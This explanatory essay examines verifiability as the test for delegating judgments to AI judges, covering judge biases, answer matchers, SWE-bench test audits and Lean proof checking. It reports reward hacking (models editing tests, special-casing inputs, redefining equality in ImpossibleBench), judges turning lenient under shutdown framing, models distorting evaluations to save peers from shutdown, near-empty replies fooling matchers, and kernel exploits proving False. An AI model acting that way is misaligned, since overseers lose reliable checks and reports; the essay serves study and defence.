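# Verifiability as the test for which judgments can be delegated to AI

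## What it means to delegate a judgment and to verify an answer

Developers of artificial intelligence use large language models (LLMs) to grade the work of other language models, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". These models score answers on benchmarks, review code before it enters a product and screen responses for harmful content. They took over much of this work from people because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Some of these judgments are safer to delegate than others, and one way to sort them is by whether anyone can check the result without trusting the model that produced it.

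When a model writes a patch for a bug in an open-source program, someone has to decide whether the patch is right. A programmer can read it or run the project's tests on it. A second model can rate it, or the model that wrote it can rate its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of this kind with test results. Models wrote patches for real issues from public code repositories and scored each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. When the score was requested in a fresh conversation, it separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch outscores a randomly chosen broken one, was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the request followed in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and scored the patch in a single reply. In these two cases models scored their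 own patches more leniently, and the scores of broken patches rose most. Measuring this leniency required the tests, because their results didn't depend on any model's opinion.

### Judges, checkers and their errors

The patch is an *answer*, which here means any piece of work being judged, such as a number, a program, a proof, a report, or a plan. A model that evaluates an answer is an *AI judge*, and its output ("correct" or "incorrect", a score, or a ranking) is its *verdict*. A *checker* is a fixed mechanical procedure, such as a test suite, that accepts or rejects an answer.

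A checker normally returns the same result each time it runs on the same answer, but an AI judge may not. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges repeatedly compared the same responses across 29 tasks. On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 votes.

Judges and checkers can both make two kinds of error. A *false accept* passes a wrong answer, and a *false reject* fails a right one. One is usually worse than the other. Rejecting a good patch wastes a programmer's afternoon, while accepting a bad one puts a bug into the product. Repeated voting makes a judge more consistent but doesn't correct errors that it makes every time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that a judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged,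 and should change when a small edit does. The judges in the study scored 0.945 on the first requirement and only 0.319 on the second. Agreement with human graders is also weaker evidence of a good judge than it might seem, since simple models that used only surface features reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of graded conversations.

### Why a misaligned judge changes the problem

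A *misaligned judge* is an AI judge whose verdicts serve something other than the accuracy its users want. The term covers a judge that knowingly passes sabotaged code and one whose training has biased it towards verdicts people like to hear.

Users can estimate an ordinary judge's false-accept rate by testing it on answers whose correctness they already know. If the rate is 5%, they can expect the judge to accept about one bad answer in twenty. A misaligned judge might have the same 5% rate in the same trial, but the bad answers it accepts could include the one in a thousand that does serious damage. It could also behave differently when the answers look like a trial. A good record, the usual reason to trust an instrument, is therefore much weaker evidence here. The result of a test suite does not depend on the judge's aims, although a model that writes the patch can still exploit gaps in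 the tests.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated consequences change AI judges' verdicts. They gave three open-weight judges the same 1,520 responses under different instructions, some with an added sentence saying that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining or shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its deployment. In the largest shift, a judge flagged 33.1% of borderline-harmful responses as unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% after the sentence about deployment. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of its 4,560 judgments. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that figure includes comparisons with no change, some of them on polite refusals that the judges almost never flagged to begin with. The deployment result also fits badly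 with a strategic motive, since a judge concerned about the stakes should have become stricter. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the leniency comes from a trained habit of avoiding conflict.

Other work suggests favouritism. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models from several companies distorted evaluations and took other unauthorised steps to save another model from shutdown. An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found that models similarly favoured human employees at risk of dismissal. This makes special loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation, though the evaluations were still wrong.

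The evidence on whether AI systems are loyal to their developers is mixed. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators, but its separate test of judges from seven developers found no significant partiality towards the judge's own developer, with every confidence interval including zero. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points above the others on about 450 transcripts, and judges from OpenAI and Google gave Claude models similar leads of 0.39 and 0.35. This suggests that the Claude models did better, provided the outside judges do not share the Claude judge's preferences. But *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that judges can prefer the outputs of related models, so agreement between models is not automatically independent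 confirmation.

Users of AI judges need independent checks because a verdict looks the same whether or not the judge is misaligned. None of this establishes that the judges now in use are misaligned in the strong sense.

### What makes an answer verifiable

*Verifiability* is how easily and reliably someone can establish that an answer or verdict is correct without trusting whoever produced it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists it among eleven task characteristics that bear on whether to delegate, along with criticality, reversibility and subjectivity. According to the paper, highly verifiable tasks such as mathematical proofs permit "trustless" delegation, whereas open-ended research needs either an already trusted delegate or laborious oversight.

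It also matters who can do the checking. Economists call information verifiable when a third party such as a court can establish it. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, uses this to explain why people can insure themselves against rain but not against feeling discouraged, even though they know when they are discouraged. A commentary from the publisher O'Reilly describes an AI-generated biography of the software developer Tim Bray with subtle errors that only Bray would notice, so an ordinary reader could hardly verify it.

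The table places six kinds of answer along the range, from the most verifiable to the least.

| Answer | What someone can check without trusting its author | What still rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A small program confirms every step | Whether the formal statement matches the claim people care about |
| A numerical answer | Comparison with a known answer, or substitution back into the problem | Whether the known answer is right; the reasoning behind the number |
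| Code with tests | Whether the tests pass | Behaviour that no test covers |
| A replication of a research paper, graded by rubric | Some items by running code | Items that need reading; anything the rubric omits |
| The quality of an essay | Quotations, dates, length | Whether the essay is good |
| The soundness of a safety assessment | Individual calculations and experiments | Whether the evidence adds up to the conclusion |

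Answers can be ranked only roughly by how easy they are to check, and an answer's rank can change. Anyone can check the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but checking a long sum without an answer key takes as much work as doing it. How easily code can be checked depends on the quality of its tests, which people choose. Alperen Keles, a writer on software verification, doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system, so passing the tests confirms only what somebody thought to test.

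A rubric, a list of specific criteria, is meant to make an answer easier to verify. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, presents them as a way to constrain judges that are otherwise unstable and easily swayed by the order or length of responses. But if a model decides whether each criterion is met, we still have to trust its judgment on each one. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that disagreement remains on subjective tasks even when rubrics are precise.

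They have a bolder proposal for the bottom of the table, which is to keep splitting any task that is too subjective, costly or complex to verify until each part fits an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty this creates for a safety assessment (the case that an AI system is safe enough to deploy), which is that people can combine individually correct pieces of research into an overconfident whole. Combining the pieces is itself a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria of success, and the checks on the parts do not cover it.

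### Verifier's law, and what it leaves open

The best-known argument for the importance of verifiability concerns training. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet works can take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do much the same for code.

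From this Wei derives his "verifier's law": the more verifiable a task is, the easier it becomes to train a model to do it, in direct proportion. He adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth).
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
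- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely (low noise).
- Solutions to a single problem are easy to rank by quality (continuous reward).

His evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because hard-to-verify tasks mostly never became benchmarks, so there are few to compare against.

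In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, reached a similar view in a passage that the developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Karpathy focuses on how far an AI can "practice" a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one.

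Both accounts are about what people can train models to do. Whether to believe a particular model's verdict is a separate question and can have a different answer. Training needs fast checks because a model learns from a great many attempts, but a user who wants to trust one proof can wait overnight for the checker to finish. Training may tolerate more noise in the checks, because occasional wrong rewards can average out over thousands of examples, but there is no such averaging in a single decision about a single patch.

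A check that was available in training may also be missing when the model is used. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with test cases, from those that can be checked only with privileged information, such as competition mathematics with the official answers. A developer who has the answer key can train on the second kind very effectively. A user with a new problem has no key and must take the model's answer on trust, even if its record is excellent.

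AI judges can have the same gap, because developers can measure a judge's accuracy only where they already know the right verdicts, but use it where they don't. Khullar and colleagues found a similar problem even in ordinary code review. Models were most lenient when rating work they had just produced, and showed little or no leniency toward patches from other sources. A developer who validated a reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's patches would therefore overestimate how accurately it reviews its own work.

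### Four ways a check can enter

The simplest arrangement is to replace the judge with an automatic check. A software patch, for example, passes or fails its tests, and no model's opinion affects the result. People then have to trust the checker and whoever decided what it should test. Wei's main example, Google's AlphaEvolve, generates candidate solutions and scores them automatically. One of its problems is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Anyone can measure a proposed arrangement and confirm that it beats the previous record without trusting the system that found it, but the measurement does not prove that no smaller hexagon exists.

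A check can also test evidence that the judge supplies. For example, a judge might reject the patch and attach an input that should crash the program. The programmer can run the program on that input, and a crash confirms the bug without any need to trust the judge. Such evidence is called a *witness*. Only some claims have witnesses, and a judge that reports no bug has no comparable evidence to supply.

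Often a check covers only part of the work. The tests might exercise the function that the patch repairs but ignore its effect on security. A model can learn to exploit this gap because it is the same for every patch. Or a programmer might read one patch in twenty with care and leave the rest to the AI judge. Nineteen patches then get no independent reading, but the judge has no fixed gap to exploit, provided it cannot predict which patches the programmer will read.

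No test settles whether the patch is the right design for the project, or whether the maintainers will regret it in three years. Tomašev and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a trusted auditor, or to a panel of agents rewarded for agreeing with the majority. Either may well improve the verdicts, but both rely on further judges, and agents that share training data and blind spots can agree on the wrong answer.

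## Exact answers and executable tests

A developer who wants to replace an AI judge with a mechanical check usually has two options. If the task has one right result, such as a number, software can compare the model's answer with a key. If the answer is a program, the developer can run it on inputs for which someone has already worked out the right outputs. Both checks rely on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the result to be valid. An answer key's trusted base includes the key and the comparison software, while a test suite's includes the tests and whatever stops the model from editing them.

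### Matching an answer against a key

To compare a response with the answer key, the software first extracts the final answer from the response, which may contain pages of working. It then normalises that answer by removing differences, such as stray spaces, that don't affect its value. Finally, it checks the answer against the key, either by fixed rules or by asking a language model whether the two agree.

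A correct answer can be rejected at any of these steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which seven islands each have treasure with probability 1/5, and the question is how likely it is that exactly four do. The key had 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the rule rejected it because it wasn't written as a fraction. On 500 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, the rule-based matcher wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none.

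*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that developers use to train models. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accepted were correct, but the matchers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

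Much of this depends on configuration. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning by construction, so every rejection had to be an error and nobody had to judge individual cases. Four widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. For one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it was meant to handle. In a similar case from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a model gave the right ten integers but split them between two answer boxes. One matching tool accepted the answer and two others rejected it.

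Rules occasionally accept wrong answers too. One numeric matcher in the audit by Xin treats two numbers as equal if the gap between them is small enough relative to their size. It never accepted an answer that was off by one below 10,000 but always did from 10,000 upwards, so it would accept 25,001 when the correct answer is 25,000. That is harmless for an estimate but wrong for a counting problem, and a developer who tested the matcher only on small numbers would miss it.

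The answer key can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found faulty reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. Even a correct key can be used to check only the result, not the reasoning.

### Letting a model do the matching

Nobody can write rules for every way of expressing an answer, so developers often have a language model do the comparison. The model receives the question, the response and the answer key, and returns yes or no. This is a narrow kind of AI judging, because the key already gives the right answer. On ordinary answers, the model is more accurate than the rules. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a rule-based matcher agreed with the correct label on 67% of a public set of such comparisons, and GPT-4o agreed on 94%.

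A model used as a matcher can also fail badly by accepting replies that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues were training a model, with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B as the matcher, when the training collapsed. The model had learned to reply with only a phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the matcher kept marking correct. The researchers then tried ten near-empty replies, including a single space and a single colon, on five sets of questions. None of these replies contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false accept.

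| Model doing the matching | Average false-accept rate | Worst case (one reply on one set of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| A 7B model trained to resist such replies | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The obvious remedies had mixed results. Asking the matcher to reason step by step and taking the majority of five votes cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error on one dataset from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised a smaller Qwen model's error on grade-school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the prompt worked better, reducing Qwen2.5-72B's error on the same arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. A matcher that sees the question may work out the answer itself and then attribute it to the response, although the experiment doesn't establish this. On open-domain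 questions, where a matcher often needs the question to interpret the answer, removing it reduced the error only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

The resistant model in the last row of the table was trained on an additional 20,000 responses, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled wrong. None of the ten test replies was among them, which is encouraging. But Gupta and Joshi describe a similar repair that was partly undone by a new search for fooling phrases, with false-accept rates of 8.75% to 31% against the repaired judges. Such a repair therefore reliably covers only phrases already found.

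*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recommends rules wherever they rarely accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and a hybrid elsewhere. In one hybrid that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model rechecks only the answers that the rules rejected. This recovers many correct answers with little compute, but the small model can also accept wrong answers that the rules caught. The number of false accepts therefore depends on the small model, and its developers did not report how often it accepts wrong answers.

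Matching is still a good candidate for delegation, even when a model does it, because a person can usually check a verdict by comparing two short expressions in a few seconds. A misaligned matcher would have little room to hide wrong verdicts from someone who read a random sample of its output, and a lone colon marked "correct" is easy to spot. The failures above did their damage in an automated loop where nobody was reading the verdicts.

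### What the error rates mean for accepted answers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, 300 of them correct, and the checker has a false-reject rate of 10% and a false-accept rate of 5%. The checker accepts 270 of the 300 correct solutions and 35 of the 700 wrong ones. Of the 305 solutions the user receives, 35, or 11.5%, are wrong, which is more than double the 5% a user might have expected from the false-accept rate.

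Passing the checker is weaker evidence that a solution is correct when the task is harder for the model, because fewer of the solutions are right to begin with. If 800 of the 1,000 had been correct, the same checker would have accepted 720 right solutions and 10 wrong ones, so only 1.4% of the accepted solutions would be wrong. If 50 had been correct, it would have accepted 45 right ones and about 47 wrong ones.

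False accepts also contribute more than false rejects to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the original case, eliminating every false reject would lower that share only from 11.5% to 10.4%, while halving the false accepts would lower it to about 6%. A user who cares mostly about the quality of accepted answers should therefore prefer an overly strict rule-based matcher to an overly lenient model.

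Errors often aren't random, though this arithmetic treats them as if they were. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how much an error harms training depends less on its rate than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the trained model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python", a repeatable error that the model could learn to exploit, and the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker.

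### What a test suite samples

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares each output with the one the suite's author expected. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes a typical task. The program must extract part of a string by counting visible characters, so an emoji stored as several symbols counts as one. The human-written suite has 26 tests in ten categories. One test checks that, given "hello" and positions 0 and 3, the program returns "hel". Others use emoji with skin tones, negative positions, and positions past the end of the string.

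A test suite for a program that accepts any string can cover only some of the infinitely many possible inputs. A program that passes is right on the tested cases and, unless its author wrote it just to pass the tests, probably on similar ones. Tests of its output don't show whether it runs fast enough or whether another programmer could maintain it.

Most of the evidence on how well such suites work comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch must pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with older tests that check that nothing else has broken. The project's developers wrote the new tests to check their particular fix, so the tests can reject a patch over details that aren't in the bug report, or accept one that leaves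 part of the reported problem unfixed.

### Tests that reject correct programs

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of the 138 of these problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

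In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not share. One task was to improve diagrams of Python code, and its tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which was not in the description. A correct patch that used a different name crashed before any test ran. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was not in the description. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three bugs in one change, and the task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three. Another 5.1% had assorted other faults.

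The 59.4% figure applies to problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. If all the unaudited problems are sound, about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. This is still above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated for the whole benchmark.

When tests are overly strict, a pass also partly measures what was in the model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the release notes of the software that introduced it.

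OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later the same year. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two groups separately reviewed the flagged tasks. In one review, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 being judged broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

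Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true figure could be higher. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' change histories.

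The two reviews disagreed most about tests that were too weak. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. This matters if AI is to audit tests as well as pass them, because weak tests let wrong work through.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

An audit that starts from failed problems is poorly suited to finding false accepts. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for them directly by strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It added tests for code that the existing ones never reached, and generated plausible but wrong patches to see which ones the tests accepted. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

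Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since new tests, like old ones, can be too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference patch.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) uses a stricter standard of proof. A model tried to write wrong patches that passed a task's tests, and an attempt counted only if the patch failed an extra test that the reference solution passed. The model succeeded on nearly a quarter of the tasks it attempted from a second version of SWE-bench Pro, and on a few per cent or less in two benchmarks of command-line work. These rates are lower bounds, because a better attacker might succeed on more tasks. On two tasks, the tests covered only unrelated work that developers had bundled into the same change, so a patch that ignored the bug would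 pass.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Passing the tests matters less to a software project than whether its maintainers would merge the patch into the main code. METR compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The researchers read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Of those four, one had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a person to do such a task from scratch. These numbers are rough because the researchers reviewed so few patches and did not maintain the projects themselves.

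METR (2026) later ran a larger study with actual maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, without knowing who or what had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which suggests that merge decisions depend partly on noise or taste. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and they would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

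The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code, which a better test suite could in principle have caught. They rejected others for being badly written or ignoring the project's conventions, which no ordinary test would have caught. A suite's false-accept rate therefore depends on what the user wanted. Accepting a badly written patch that works is correct if the user wanted only working code, but it is a false accept if the user wanted code the maintainers would merge.

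Several limitations make the size of the gap uncertain. The models had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. METR also found weak evidence that the gap was growing over time, but the trend is not statistically significant when the analysis includes only the leading model of each period.

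METR's study and OpenAI's audit can both be right about false rejects. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue, but a sample that small is compatible with a rate several times higher. OpenAI also checked whether the tests would reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether the rejected patches were correct. A model may get a hard problem wrong whether or not its tests are fair.

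### Retrying against a leaky checker

An error rate applies to a single submission, but coding agents rarely submit only once. Suppose a solver never writes a correct program, and each wrong program independently has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one passes about 64% of the time. A user who sees only the program that passed, and not the failures that may have come before it, would badly overrate the solver.

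The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. A solver needs a different wrong program for each new chance of passing a test suite, whereas an inconsistent AI judge may accept a program it rejected earlier.

Tries can also depend on each other because some tasks have weaker tests than others. If 5% of tasks have tests that accept almost anything, and the tests for the rest accept no wrong answers, 20 tries produce a wrong answer that passes on 5% of tasks, the same as one try. The evidence suggests that real suites are partly like this. According to Gupta and Joshi, an attacker with one attempt per task found a wrong patch that passed on 18.4% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%. If every task had been equally vulnerable and the tries had been independent, two attempts would have reached 33%.

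A solver that is told which test it failed can aim its next try at that test, so its chance of passing may rise with each attempt. A developer can limit this by capping the number of submissions, or by keeping some tests back for a single final run that gives the solver no feedback.

### Cheating when no honest pass exists

Some wrong programs pass their tests by accident, and others pass because the model wrote them to satisfy the tests rather than do the task. Researchers call the second case *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a check in a way that defeats its purpose. It is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because programs can pass with or without it.

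*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for coding tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles, so that they contradicted the written description. The "one-off" version changed a single expected output, so that a function that should return 2, for example, had to return 3. The "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. On SWE-bench, the study discarded any altered task that the original human patch or an empty patch could still pass. The instructions told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass broke the instructions.

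GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. To pass, some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected value, or that counted the test's calls to a function so it could return two different results for the same input. Some redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

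These rates are not estimates of how often the models cheat in normal work, where an honest solution usually exists. They also come from a setting in which the models could read and edit the test files, and from models of 2025. They do show that the result of a test suite depends on conditions which are not part of the tests, and Zhong and colleagues varied several of them:

- Wording mattered a great deal on the short puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under one loose prompt and on 1% under the strictest.
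- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored ordinary performance and stopped models from editing them, though not from writing code that recognised them.
- Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the honest pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.
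- Giving models a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, and had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The check therefore includes protecting the tests and giving the model an acceptable way to fail. If developers cannot hide the tests, they can have a second model review the work for cheating, though the check then relies on an AI judge again. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles, but 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to real software work.

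## Formal proofs

Tests show how a program behaves on chosen inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. But it can be hard to know whether the proof is right. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how the mathematician Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. His argument took hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

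In a proof assistant, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small part of the program, the *kernel*, checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, a reader can believe the theorem without knowing anything about who or what wrote the proof, as long as the kernel works and the formal theorem means what the reader thinks it means. The recent AI results in mathematics used Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013.

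### How Lean checks a proof

Lean relies on a link between logic and programming, the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type. In ordinary programming a type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In Lean the statement "P and Q" is also a type, and its values are the proofs of "P and Q". Each one is a pair, made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. Here is a complete theorem:

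```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that, for any propositions P and Q, if `h` is a proof of "P and Q", then "Q and P" holds. Everything after `:=` is the *proof term*, which pairs the second half of `h` with the first. The kernel works out the type of each piece and finds that `h.2` proves Q and `h.1` proves P, so the pair proves "Q and P". It would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because the first piece proves P where a proof of Q is required.

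People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use small search programs called tactics, or they ask a language model to write the proof. The kernel checks only the finished term, so a bug in a tactic or a deceptive proof from the model can't make a false theorem pass. A small kernel is also easier to trust than a powerful one. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of lecture notes on automated theorem proving, argues that this holds for any trusted system because a weak one only has to approve small steps.

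Formal checking lets people accept proofs that nobody can read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the language, said that it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. People who accept the proof on this basis must trust the checker and the formal statement, but they hardly need to trust Claude.

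### What still has to be trusted

The trusted base of a Lean proof is small compared with that of a test suite, but it has several parts.

| Part of the trusted base | How it can fail | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | A bug makes it accept an invalid term | Other people's independently written kernels |
| The axioms | The author adds one that contradicts the others | A command that lists the axioms a theorem uses |
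| The process in which the kernel runs | Code in the submitted file tampers with it | Checking the proof in a separate process |
| The formal statement | It differs from what people meant | Someone who understands the mathematics reads it |

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard ones, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains. An author can add others, but an axiom that contradicts the rest makes every statement provable. Two shortcuts also introduce extra assumptions. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so that people can work on one part of an argument before finishing another. The tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code and accepts its answer as proven, which adds Lean's much larger compiler to the trusted base. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes,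 including these extra assumptions, so a reader who runs it can catch both shortcuts in seconds. A reader who sees only that the file compiled may not notice them.

Kernel bugs are harder to catch, and Lean had several in July 2026. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, which is how people write new tactics. The release notes published by Lean (2026) on 22 July describe a bug that let a malicious program of this kind make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including "False". Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the notes, such programs could already cheat in cruder ways when they ran in the same process as the kernel. The recommended defence against dishonest authors is a tool called comparator, which the bug did not affect. It checks that the submitted theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement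 and uses only permitted axioms, then has a kernel re-check the proof outside the author's process.

A more serious bug followed within days. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian that quotes the developers' account, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" on 28 July and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. The kernel had failed to check one of the parameters in a certain kind of nested definition, so an invalid expression could get through. Lean's notes for the release acknowledge that this time comparator gave no protection.

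An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug. That supports the usual reason for having several kernels in different programming languages, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. But using several kernels protects much better against accidental errors than against an adversary. Kumar also showed that one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developers had only recently fixed. An attacker can therefore use a different bug in each checker, though every additional kernel still makes the attack harder.

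The developers now collect known attacks. The Collatz exploit has become Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, part of a public set of valid and invalid proofs. The Arena runs these through many checkers to see which invalid proofs they accept and which valid ones they reject. An experimental variant of nanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*. For a user worried about a misaligned author, rejecting two valid proofs matters much less than accepting an invalid one. But the variant could still accept a new kind of invalid proof.

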